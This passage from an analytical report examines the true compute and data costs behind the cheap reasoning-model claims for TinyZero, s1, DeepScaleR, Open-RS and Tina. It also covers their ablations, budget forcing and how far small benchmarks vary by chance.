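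*Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (Shin, 2025) gives the cost as under $30 for "10 H100 hours". That is a different chip but the same total of about 10 GPU-hours. The implied price of around $3 an hour is also believable. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an H100 rented for about $2.85 an hour at the start of 2024, and by August short rentals were available for $1 to $2. Ten GPU-hours would cost $29.60 at the rate behind Sky-T1's $450, and $20 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed.

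R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, about ten thousand times as many as TinyZero. It has 37 billion active parameters to TinyZero's 3 billion, which accounts for a factor of 12. Most of the rest must come from the number and length of the answers. Schmid capped his Countdown answers at 1,024 tokens, and DeepSeek's limit for R1-Zero was at least 32 times that. TinyZero used much the same method as DeepSeek, and it cost only $30 because the model was far smaller and the problem far easier.

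### What happened when others ran it

Independent replications are better evidence for the price than the second-hand accounts. In *nanoAhaMoment*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) at McGill University rewrote the whole procedure as a single file and trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The trained model solved about 60% of Countdown puzzles. Training takes less than 10 hours, according to SourcePulse's *nano-aha-moment by McGill-NLP*. The team's *Model Card for nano-aha-moment-3b* lists 64 attempts per update, an eighth of R1-Zero's 512.

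| Run | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, according to Human Progress | 2 H200s × under 5 | under 10 | under $30 |
| TinyZero, according to Shin | H100s, number not stated | 10 | $30 |
| nanoAhaMoment | 1 GPU × under 10 | under 10 | under $30 |
| Mini-R1 | 4 H100s × about 6 | 24 | $72 |

Someone outside the project could get a similar result for between $30 and $70 in computing time. The $30 figure is therefore a good estimate of the marginal cost.

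The code was harder to run than readers might expect from the price. The Volcengine guide warns that A100s, an older type of GPU, easily run out of memory with the original settings. Its writer used four 40-gigabyte A100s and advised others to use at least two. The owner of one copy of the *TinyZero* repository reported reproducing the work on two A100s. Pan and colleagues added a memory-saving option to their instructions for people who run out of memory.

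That option concerns the critic, a second neural network that predicts how much reward an attempt will earn. A critic takes up GPU memory and must be trained alongside the model. DeepSeek's group scoring method, GRPO, doesn't need one. Shin describes TinyZero as a replication of GRPO, but the instructions for its standard script are evidently written for a run with a critic, so the usual run was not an exact copy of DeepSeek's algorithm.

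Schmid also had to find settings that worked. He started with those from an earlier DeepSeek paper, but training became unstable after about 150 steps. He halved the learning rate, which sets how large each update is, and cut the penalty for drifting from the original model to a fortieth of its first value. At 45 to 60 seconds per step on four H100s, 150 steps use 7.5 to 10 GPU-hours, or $22 to $30. Each failed attempt of that length cost about as much as the $30 claimed for all of TinyZero, and Schmid mentions more than one, as well as some small trials.

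TinyZero remained a demonstration. The team at first promised a paper on the project's front page, but later removed the promise and linked to a different project of Pan's. Starlog quotes a notice that the team no longer maintains the code and that users should switch to veRL, the free RL software from ByteDance on which the team had built TinyZero. The project still attracted interest, with 12,769 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and 1,557 copies made by users, according to RepoMind's *Jiayi-Pan / TinyZero*.

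### The runs outside the $30

The $30 buys one run of one model. Pan's thread reports several others:

- base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters;
- instruction-tuned versions as well as base versions;
- three different RL algorithms;
- a second task, the multiplication of numbers.

That makes at least eight runs, if the team tried each variation once and changed one thing at a time. Pan gave no prices for them. If cost is proportional to model size, the four base models would have cost roughly $5, $15, $30 and $70. One instruction-tuned model, two more algorithms and the multiplication task, all at 3 billion parameters, would add $120. The total is roughly $240, eight times the headline figure, assuming every run worked the first time.

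TinyZero's training runs probably didn't all work. *Jiayipan's workspace*, a public log from another of Pan's RL projects, lists 89 runs. Of the 20 on its first page, only 4 finished, and 2 of those lasted less than 15 minutes. The 16 that failed, crashed or were stopped ran for about 100 hours in total, compared with about 35 for the 4 that finished. Some of the 16 may have produced something useful before they ended. The log is from a different project, so we can't infer TinyZero's failure rate from it, but it gives an idea of what ordinary RL work looks like.

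The $30 figure also leaves out salaries. Notebookcheck's *DeepSeek AI clone called TinyZero has been developed for just $30* noted at the time that the doctoral students' working hours alone must be worth far more than $30. That is obviously right, even if only one person worked on it for the three days between the repository's creation and the announcement. The figure also excludes what Alibaba paid to pretrain the Qwen models.

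Still, the $30 leaves out less than Sky-T1's $450 did. TinyZero had no teacher traces to pay for, and its data cost almost nothing because programs can generate the puzzles and mark the answers. If all the runs in the thread came to a few hundred dollars, the project's computing cost, excluding failed runs, was less than that of Sky-T1's final run.

### How far the result reaches

Pan said in the announcement that the team had validated TinyZero's result only on Countdown, not in general reasoning. A Hacker News commenter thought the team had missed an opportunity by not trying at least one small test of abstract reasoning before the announcement, and suggested ZebraLogic, a set of about 1,000 logic puzzles. The criticism seems fair, since running such a test on a 3-billion-parameter model costs very little.

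Solving Countdown puzzles isn't useful in itself. An ordinary program can try all 7,680 expressions for a four-number puzzle in a fraction of a second and never miss a solution, while the replications of TinyZero solved 50% to 60% of their puzzles after hours on data-center GPUs. TinyZero is interesting only for how its model learned to search. R1 could be used for mathematics, programming and much else, and Sky-T1, though it relied on QwQ, solved 13 of 30 AIME problems. Pan and colleagues reported no comparable score for TinyZero.

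The skill also may not carry over to other problems. Schmid suggested that training on Countdown alone may have pushed his model from reasoning in words toward listing combinations, because that is the most effective way to solve this one puzzle. Trying every combination works when there are a few hundred of them and each takes a line to check, which isn't the case for most competition mathematics problems.

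There is better evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from general reasoning to Countdown. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) compared models with 7 billion parameters on the puzzle. Direct RL on Countdown led to a score of 50.8, and distillation on other reasoning questions, none of them Countdown, led to 49.2. A good Countdown score is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, though the comparison doesn't show whether training on Countdown helps with other tasks.

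The training method has proved much more widely useful than the puzzle skill it produced. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites research in which RL on mathematics improved models across a wide range of other subjects, while SFT on mathematics alone generalized poorly. The mathematics in that research was much more varied than Countdown, though. On January 25, a day after Pan's announcement, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published an R1-Zero-style run on 8,000 mathematics problems. They had developed much of the work before R1 came out. They reported long reasoning with self-reflection and strong results on hard problems, but they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics.

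Pan described TinyZero on his website as "the first open reproduction of reasoning models", according to Mindplex's *TinyZero emulates DeepSeek for $30 on a specific task* (2025). This description is too broad, because Sky-T1 had come out two weeks earlier with its model, data and code, and TinyZero reproduced a training method on a single puzzle. Hu, Zhang and colleagues came closer to reproducing R1-Zero itself in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025). They ran large-scale RL on a base model, found that scores and answer lengths grew together as DeepSeek had reported, and tested the trained model on AIME, MATH500 and GPQA.

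## s1 and the $50 figure

On January 31, 2025, a week after the TinyZero announcement, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions released *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025), a paper on a model called s1-32B. Like Sky-T1, the model was distilled. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, while Sky-T1 had used 17,000. They reported that s1-32B beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The press reported that it had cost less than $50.

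### One run, three prices

The training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours (16 × 26 ÷ 60), which Muennighoff and colleagues round to 7. Sky-T1's run took 152 GPU-hours.

The 26-minute training time is easy to check because the training data is public. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the run required 6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ in 26 minutes at the precision the team used, so the run needed around 18% of their capacity, which is ordinary for a short run.

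Within a week the same 6.9 GPU-hours had three prices:

| Price | Where it came from | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | A guess on social media, repeated on a popular blog | $0.87 |
| About $20 | One of the authors, to TechCrunch | $2.88 |
| Under $50 | Headlines | Up to $7.21 |

The $6 figure appeared first. On February 3, Kellogg (2025) described the run in *Bluesky Thread* as "16xH100 for 26 minutes (so what, ~$6?)". Willison then recommended Kellogg's longer write-up, "The $6 R1 Competitor?", in the blog note *S1* and gave $6 as the cost without hedging. That is too low, because the run used about seven GPU-hours, and the cheapest short rentals Latent Space had found the previous August were $1 per GPU-hour, with most costing more. Kellogg may have mistaken the number of GPU-hours for dollars.

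Niklas Muennighoff, a Stanford researcher and co-first author of the paper, told TechCrunch that he could rent the necessary computing power for about $20, according to the excerpt in Bailey (2025), *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model*. This is the best of the three figures. It implies nearly the same hourly price as Sky-T1's $450. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run would have cost $14.

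The origin of the $50 is less clear. A TechCrunch article, reprinted in Kowatek's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘reasoning’ model*, attributed "under $50 in cloud compute credits" to the paper. But Muennighoff and colleagues give the number of chips and minutes, but no price, in their introduction, results section and appendix on training settings. Somebody may have rounded the rental up to a full hour, since 16 H100s at $3 an hour each cost $48. "Under $50" is true of a $20 run, though imprecise.

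SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) gives $50 in the headline and $20 in the text, where it describes the $20 as the cost of the hardware needed "to develop" the model. That is a much broader claim than Muennighoff's, which was about the cost of renting chips for the final run. It is also doubtful that the team rented chips for that run, since it did part of the work on Marlowe, a GPU cluster that Stanford paid for.

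### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The $20 covers training on 1,000 examples, but the team had to make 59 times as many to find them. It worked as follows:

1. The team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were from NuminaMath, which Sky-T1 had also used. The others included science olympiads, law-school admission tests and crosswords. Two sets were new: 182 probability questions from the qualifying exams for Stanford's statistics PhD, and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in job interviews.
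2. It sent every question to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a reasoning model that displays its steps, and saved the trace and the answer. The traces averaged 3,600 tokens.
3. It removed questions that had caused errors in Google's service, which left 54,116, and then those with formatting problems, which left 51,581.
4. Two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, tried the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with the reference solutions. The team removed every question that either model had solved, since it was probably too easy. That left 24,496.
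5. Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program then picked a subject at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until it had 1,000.

The program strongly preferred long traces, on the theory that harder problems need more thinking. It ranked the questions in each subject by the length of Gemini's trace and made each one half as likely as the one above it, so the three longest had about seven chances in eight of supplying the next pick. The team therefore needed many more traces than it used for training, because it couldn't rank a question by its trace before Gemini had written one. (It could have saved more than half of them by running step 4 before step 2.)

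The team picked 384 of the 1,000 questions without this random draw, from sources it considered high-quality: older AIME problems and GPQA science questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and MATH problems with correct answers and especially long traces. It later tested s1 on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH500, which come from the same three families. The team removed training questions that shared runs of words with test questions, but the training set still resembled the tests much more than a random sample would have. A random 1,000 from the pool would contain about 15 AIME problems and 6 GPQA questions.

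Many of the traces end in a wrong answer. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 were graded correct in a later check with Claude 3.7. If the 384 hand-picked traces were all correct, only about 150 of the other 616 were, or one in four. The team deliberately allowed wrong answers because it wanted the model to learn how to reason rather than memorize solutions. Li and colleagues' experiments training Sky-T1's base model on wrong traces suggest that this does little harm.

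### What the selection would have cost

Muennighoff and colleagues didn't price any of these steps, but they reported enough to estimate the costs. Gemini's experimental model was free to use within limits, so the team probably paid nothing for the traces. The table below instead prices them at the $0.40 per million output tokens that Google charged for the regular Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

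| Step | Amount of work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's traces | 59,029 traces, 213 million tokens | $0.40 per million tokens | $85 |
| Qwen's attempts | 2 × 51,581 answers | $0.50 per thousand answers | $50 |
| Claude's grading | 2 × 51,581 attempts | 1,500 tokens in and 200 out for each | $775 |
| Claude's sorting by subject | 24,496 questions | 700 tokens in and 10 out for each | $55 |
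| **Total** | | | **$965** |

Each Qwen attempt is priced at a quarter of what NovaSky paid per answer from Sky-T1, because ordinary models write much shorter answers. Grading is the largest item and the least certain, because its token count is a guess. The grader had to read the question, the attempt and the reference solution, and then explain its verdict. A 50% bulk discount on Claude would cut the total to about $550. At $1.20 per million tokens, the highest price that LLM Stats listed for QwQ, the traces would cost $255 and the total would be about $1,135.

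The data cost something like $1,000 at list prices, around fifty times as much as the training run that everyone priced. Most of that went on finding out which questions were hard, and only a small part on the teacher's traces. Sky-T1's data probably cost about as much as its final run, or less. s1's final run was much cheaper partly because the team had spent more effort choosing its training data.

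Anyone repeating the run can skip all of this because the team released the 1,000 examples along with the model and the code. For somebody who starts from those files, $20 is a good estimate of the marginal cost.

### Was the selection worth it?

The team tested its selection method by training the same base model on other sets from the same pool. These ablations are the best evidence that the cost of selection should be counted. The model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 of the cleaned-up examples and 26.7% for a set spread evenly over the subjects without regard to difficulty. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen set.

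Muennighoff and colleagues also calculated how much of these differences chance could explain. They randomly sampled the test problems 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, compared the two models on each sample, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

| Training set | Difference from the chosen 1,000 on AIME 2024, in points | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | −27 to −3 | About 7 |
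| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | −40 to −10 | About 7 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | −37 to 0 | About 7 |
| All 59,000 | −13 to +20 | 394 |

The chosen set is probably better than a random one, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The intervals account for chance in which problems are on the test, but not in which 1,000 examples were drawn for the random set, and the team seems to have made only one draw. On the science questions, the interval for the difference between the random and chosen sets includes zero, and the set with the longest traces scored 59.6%, two points above the chosen set. Some of the advantage on AIME may come from the old AIME problems among the 384 direct picks rather than from the general method.

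s1 became famous for the result in the last row. It's fair to conclude from it that the other 58,000 examples added much less than the first 1,000. But the evidence doesn't establish that more data "didn't improve performance **at all**", which Kellogg thought was the most surprising result. The interval runs up to +20 points, so the full set could be better by six problems out of 30 and this test would not have shown it reliably.

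Training on the full set of 59,000 examples for comparison cost about $1,180 at $3 per GPU-hour, which was expensive for this project. The three alternative sets of 1,000 bring the ablations to about 415 GPU-hours, or $1,245, and the priced run brings the total to about 420 GPU-hours. The team needed the full-set run to support its main claim, since nobody could know that 1,000 examples were nearly as good as 59,000 without trying the 59,000.

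The team ran at least one more experiment, on how much of each example the model sees in training. Cutting the examples off at 4,096 tokens removed the ending from 74% of them. The resulting model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and wrote 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem, while the model trained on whole examples scored 50.0% and wrote 6,984. A model that rarely sees a trace reach its answer doesn't learn when to stop. Shorter examples save memory in training, so a group trying to economize could easily have made this mistake and ended up with a less accurate model that cost about three times as much to use.

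The selection, the ablations and the final run add up to about $2,250, more than a hundred times Muennighoff's $20. This total assumes each run worked the first time. The team says it used 90 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 during development, so it evidently tested earlier versions, but it doesn't report how many. The total also excludes the ten authors' time and the pretraining of the Qwen model.

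### Budget forcing

The other half of the paper is about how long the model thinks once it has been trained. A reasoning model ends its working with a special marker and then writes its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues control this point from outside, with a method they call budget forcing:

- To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker once the model has used up its allowance of tokens, and the model has to answer with whatever it has.
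- To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the marker when the model tries to stop and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model then carries on from there, often by checking what it has just written.

In the paper's example, s1 is asked to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, misses one, and concludes there are 2. The software stops it from ending its reasoning and adds "Wait". The model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

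The method needs no further training. It raised s1's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3% when the software added "Wait" twice, and to 56.7% with four times. That is 15, 16 and 17 problems. The choice of word hardly matters on this evidence: "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left the score at 50.0%, one problem below "Wait". After about six additions the gains flattened out, and blocking the ending too often could send the model into a loop. (Willison pointed out that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.)

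Telling the model in the prompt how many tokens to use did not work, because it couldn't count them reliably. The team also tried sampling answers until one was short enough. With this method, scores fell as the limit rose, apparently because the short answers tended to be those where the model had been on the right track from the start. At the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, it took an average of 655 tries per problem, or nearly 20,000 answers for the 30 problems. At NovaSky's rate of $2 per thousand answers, this one test of a rejected method would have cost about $40, twice as much as training s1.

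Training is a one-time cost, but users pay for longer reasoning with every question. Budget forcing seems to add little to that expense. At its highest AIME score, s1 averaged 7,320 reasoning tokens per problem, only about 5% more than the 6,984 the team measured in its training-length experiment, although the two measurements may not be fully comparable. Long reasoning in general is the bigger expense. At $2 per thousand answers, 10,000 questions would cost a user another $20, as much as the training run.

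### How s1 compared

These are the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues list, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base) | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | not public | 60.0 | – | – |
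| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke's model | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 by DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | not public | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The improvement over the base model is real. On MATH500, s1 solved 45 more of the 500 problems, a gap more than four times its standard error. On AIME, it solved 17 problems to the base model's 8. The team also let the base model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1, so the fine-tuning did more than raise the odds of a lucky guess.

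The evidence for s1's lead over OpenAI's o1-preview is weaker. The paper's abstract puts the lead at "up to 27%", but that is a relative figure (56.7 ÷ 44.6 = 1.27). The absolute lead is 12 percentage points, or fewer than four AIME problems. The 95% interval for a score of 17 out of 30 runs from about 39% to 74%, which includes o1-preview's score and extends as far as o1's, but excludes R1's. The 7.5-point lead on MATH500 is better evidence because that test has many more problems. On the science questions, s1 trails o1-preview by almost 14 points, and Sky-T1 also trailed it there. The abstract claims a lead only in mathematics.

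The table also slightly overstates what budget forcing achieves, because the s1 row seems to combine the best setting for each test. In the appendix, adding "Wait" four times gave 56.7% on AIME, 92.2% on MATH500 and 58.6% on GPQA. Adding it twice gave 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA, but only 53.3% on AIME. A user who had to pick one setting in advance would get slightly lower scores than the table reports.

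s1 came within one AIME problem of its teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues took this as a sign that the distillation had worked well, and it probably had, but the comparison is thin. Google's service kept refusing to answer test questions, so the team typed all 30 AIME problems into Gemini's web page by hand and skipped the two longer tests.

Small differences in the test procedure can change these scores considerably. The team found that scores could vary noticeably between runs even with the same random seed, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token after thousands of identical ones and lead to a different answer. The paper lists DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in its main results and at 58.3% in an appendix, a gap of about four problems. It also reports 26.7% for the Qwen base model, which NovaSky had measured at 16.7%.

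s1 did worse on the 2025 AIME. The test took place in February, after the model's release, so nobody could have tuned the model or its data to it. Without budget forcing, s1 solved 26.7% of the problems, about half its 2024 score, and with "Wait" added four times, it solved 36.7%. R1's score fell much less, from 79.8% to 70.0%. The new problems may have been harder, but s1 was further behind R1 than the 2024 results suggested.

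### Why so few examples were enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model could already reason because it was pretrained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of written-out reasoning. They think fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates" the ability. They compare this to LIMA, a 2023 study in which 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant.

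The team didn't test this hypothesis by repeating the run on a base model with different pretraining, but it fits the numbers. The 4.7 million tokens of training data are a tiny fraction of what the model had already read, and about half of the traces led to wrong answers, so they can't have taught it much mathematics. If the hypothesis is right, Alibaba had already paid for most of s1's ability, and the $20 paid for bringing it out. Experiments with other base models can address how much the Qwen models in particular contributed.

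### s1.1 and the change of teacher

Seven days after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, which kept the same 1,000 questions and training procedure but replaced Gemini's traces with new ones from R1. Ryan Marten of Bespoke Labs generated them. Bespoke had paid about $800 for the R1 traces behind its own 17,000 examples, so 1,000 traces would have cost about $50 at that rate. The training run would have cost another $20.

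The new teacher made little difference on AIME 2024, where s1.1 scored 56.7% without budget forcing, but it raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. MATH500 rose from 92.6% to 94.4% and GPQA from 56.6% to 60.6%. Adding "Wait" no longer helped on either AIME, which suggests that training on R1's traces had already taught the model to check its work for as long as was useful. The paper calls s1.1 "significantly better" than s1, which the AIME 2025 result supports, while the model card by simplescaling, the team's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calls it "slightly better".

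Only the traces changed, so this is a cleaner test of the teacher's value than Bespoke's rerun of Sky-T1, which also changed the answer check. Spending about $70 let the model solve seven more problems on the 2025 test, but this was possible only because DeepSeek had released R1 less than three weeks earlier. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher, found the results worse than with R1, and didn't publish the scores. The headline figure leaves out that run too. Later researchers have mostly focused on the R1 version. For example, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a survey from August 2026, treats s1.1-32B as the family's main model.

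R1 also had a legal advantage. Google's terms of service forbid using Gemini's API, the interface through which programs send it questions, to "develop models that compete with" Google's own, as The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* noted when s1 came out. Whether a free research model competes with Gemini is debatable, but a company that wanted to sell a model trained on Gemini's outputs would have had to take the clause seriously. Similar clauses figure in later disputes over distillation. DeepSeek's license for R1, which replaced Gemini as the teacher in s1.1, expressly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs.

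## DeepScaleR, Open-RS and Tina: cheap reinforcement learning on a model R1 had already taught

DeepSeek was among the first to train other models on R1's outputs. The smallest of its six distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as Sky-T1 or s1. Between February and April 2025, three groups improved it with RL and reported much lower costs than DeepSeek's.

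Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley came first, with a blog post on a model called DeepScaleR. In March, Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, presented Open-RS, a set of three models. In April, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, presented a family of models from the University of Southern California. These are the groups' own figures:

| Project | GPUs | GPU-hours | Stated cost | AIME 2024, start → best |
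|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8 to 32 A100s | 3,800 | $4,500 | 28.8% → 43.1% |
| Open-RS | 4 A40s × 24 hours | 96 | $42 | 28.8% → 46.7% |
| Tina | 2 L40S × about 4 hours | about 8 | $9, including $1 for testing | 23.3% → 43.3% |

On these numbers, the cost of a 15- to 20-point gain fell by a factor of 500 in about two months. The costs are roughly right, but most of the gains reported for the cheapest models disappeared when other researchers repeated the tests.

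### What the free download already contained

Alibaba had pretrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and DeepSeek had then used SFT to train it on the 800,000 samples made with R1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports test scores from before and after DeepSeek's training. Alibaba's version solved 11.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and DeepSeek's solved 28.7%. On MATH500, the score rose from 51.7% to 84.9%. Some of the difference arises because Alibaba's version can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time. The three RL projects therefore started with a model that had already gained 17 points on AIME, about twice what the best of them added in the same tests.

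DeepSeek gave no price for the small models. At the rate Bespoke Labs paid for R1's traces, about $800 for 17,000, the 800,000 samples would cost around $38,000. Training one of the small models on them would cost only about $320, if the samples average 5,000 tokens and the model goes through them twice, because that takes about 16 times the computation of s1's run. Neither estimate includes the cost of training R1 itself.

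Like Sky-T1 and s1, the three projects therefore depended on a teacher model, but another company had already done the distillation. This is easy to miss in the papers. Dang and Ngo's cost tables list "0" under SFT data for Open-RS, and they write that they skipped SFT because they expected the model's pretraining to be sufficient. They did no SFT themselves, but the model they started from had already been trained with SFT on R1's traces. TinyZero differs from these projects because it did start without a teacher.

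### DeepScaleR: short answers first

Luo and colleagues trained on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers, including the AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. Their $4,500 figure works out to $1.18 per GPU-hour.

The cost of RL depends heavily on how long the model's answers are. According to Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, a follow-up from the Chinese company Tencent, doubling the permitted length at least doubles the computation. Luo and colleagues had noticed that the model's longest answers were often repetitive, so they began with a low limit and raised it twice:

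1. **About 8,000 tokens, for 1,040 steps.** At first, more than 40% of the answers ran into the limit. An answer that stops before its result can't earn the reward for being correct, so the training favored shorter reasoning.
2. **About 16,000 tokens, for 480 steps.** The answers had started to grow again, and the team gave them room.
3. **About 24,000 tokens, for the last 230 steps or so.** Progress at the second limit had leveled off.

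The AIME score reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages, according to *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model card for a later release from the same project.

Luo and colleagues estimated that copying R1's procedure directly, with 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would have taken 70,000 A100-hours even for a model this small. They therefore claimed an 18-fold reduction in compute. The staged limits account for only part of it. If every answer filled its limit, running the same 1,750 steps at 32,000 tokens would produce about 2.6 times as many tokens as the three stages. Cutting the steps from 8,000 to 1,750 accounts for another factor of 4.6, and was possible largely because the model could already reason.

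The estimate of 70,000 A100-hours also looks too high. DeepSeek later reported 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, which has about 25 times as many active parameters. An H800 is perhaps two to three times as fast as an A100, so the estimate amounts to a quarter to a third of R1-Zero's computing time for a much smaller model. Luo and colleagues couldn't have known DeepSeek's figure at the time, but their saving is relative to a run that nobody carried out.

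The $4,500 figure depends on the hourly price assumed for an A100. Dang and Ngo put DeepScaleR's cost at $3,629, using $1.89 per GPU-hour and only 1,920 GPU-hours. They seem to have multiplied 8 GPUs by 240 hours, although Song and colleagues report that the later stages used 16 and then 32 GPUs. At $1.89, the full 3,800 GPU-hours would cost about $7,200.

### Open-RS: one day on four GPUs

Dang and Ngo limited themselves to four A40s, an older and cheaper type of GPU, for 24 hours. At about $0.44 per GPU-hour, the 96 GPU-hours cost $42. They kept the run small by using 7,000 problems, generating six answers to each, and capping each answer at about 4,000 tokens.

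Open-RS took most of its problems from two earlier low-cost projects, s1 and DeepScaleR. It started with s1's pool of 59,029 questions, kept the 31,323 with a clearly marked mathematical answer, and used two small models to remove easy, unclear and multi-part questions, which left 18,615. Similar filtering cut DeepScaleR's 40,315 problems to 21,044. The final set of 7,000 had 3,000 problems from each filtered set and 1,000 easier ones. The $42 figure for Open-RS doesn't include the cost of running the filtering models.

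The $42 figure is too low as the cost of developing all three models, because the paper describes three experiments, which would cost $126 if each used its full day. It is too high as the cost of repeating only the best-scoring model, Open-RS3. All three released models were saved early in training, and Open-RS3 came from step 50 of the third experiment. The first experiment reached 500 steps in its 24 hours, so if the third's steps took about as long, training to step 50 would have cost about $4.

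Dang and Ngo stopped early because training soon made the models worse. They reported that after 150 to 200 steps, scores fell and the models began to mix languages. They also reported that 50 steps raised Open-RS3's AIME score by 18 points but its MATH500 score by only 1.6, which should have made readers suspicious of the AIME gain.

### Tina: $9 and $526

Wang and colleagues reduced the cost further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

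output = W × input + A × B × input

For example, a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix has about 2.4 million numbers. With the thickness of 32 that Wang and colleagues used, A and B together have 98,304, or 4% as many. The computer still has to run the whole model, but it needs to store updates only for the add-on. The saved memory helped the team fit both the training and the software that generates answers on two L40S cards, which rented for about $1 an hour each.

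LoRA was only one reason for Tina's low price. The best Tina model used Open-RS's 7,000 problems and the reward scheme from Open-RS's second experiment. One full pass through the problems took about 14 GPU-hours, compared with 96 for Open-RS, but Tina ran on L40S chips, which are newer and faster than Open-RS's A40s, and generated four answers per problem instead of six.

The paper is unusually clear about what its figures cover:

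| What the price covers | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best run up to its best checkpoint | $8 | $1 | **$9** |
| The whole of that run, with every checkpoint tested | $14 | $17 | $31 |
| The five main models | $213 | $62 | $275 |
| Every experiment in the paper | $396 | $130 | **$526** |

The individual entries in the paper add up to $526, 58 times the headline figure of $9. The lower figure is a fair estimate of the marginal cost for somebody who already knows that step 450 of this run gave the best result. Wang and colleagues had to spend at least $31 to find that out, more than half of it on testing. They also tried other data sets, learning rates, add-on sizes and a second RL algorithm.

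Wang and colleagues deserve credit for stating this total in their paper's introduction, since no other project in this group published a comparable one. The total still excludes some development costs, including staff and the work of creating the model the team downloaded for free, and it may exclude some preliminary runs that the paper mentions. The team also avoided a costly search for good settings by taking them from Open-RS and from Open R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of DeepSeek's work. The dollar amounts are rental prices for computing time, although the university's own center provided that time.

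The abstract also claims a 260-fold cost reduction. This figure seems to be Dang and Ngo's $3,629 for DeepScaleR divided by Tina's $14 for a full pass, so it depends on their low count of DeepScaleR's hours. Tina cost a third as much as Open-RS.

### How far 30 problems move by chance

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The random seed, a number that fixes these choices, therefore affects the score.

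Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 AIME problems, never solves 17, and has a 45% chance on each of the other 8. On average it solves 5 + 8 × 0.45 = 8.6 problems, or 28.7%. The standard deviation is √(8 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 1.4 problems, or 4.7 percentage points. This example is invented, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same average, 28.7%, and a standard deviation of 4.8 points for the model all three projects started from.

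In a single run, this imaginary model will often solve 7 problems (23%) or 10 (33%), and it has about a 9% chance of solving 11 or more. Picking the best of several results makes the problem worse. If a team tests 17 checkpoints from training that did not improve the model, the chance that at least one of them solves 11 or more is about 79%. The team could then report 36.7%, an apparent gain of 8 points.

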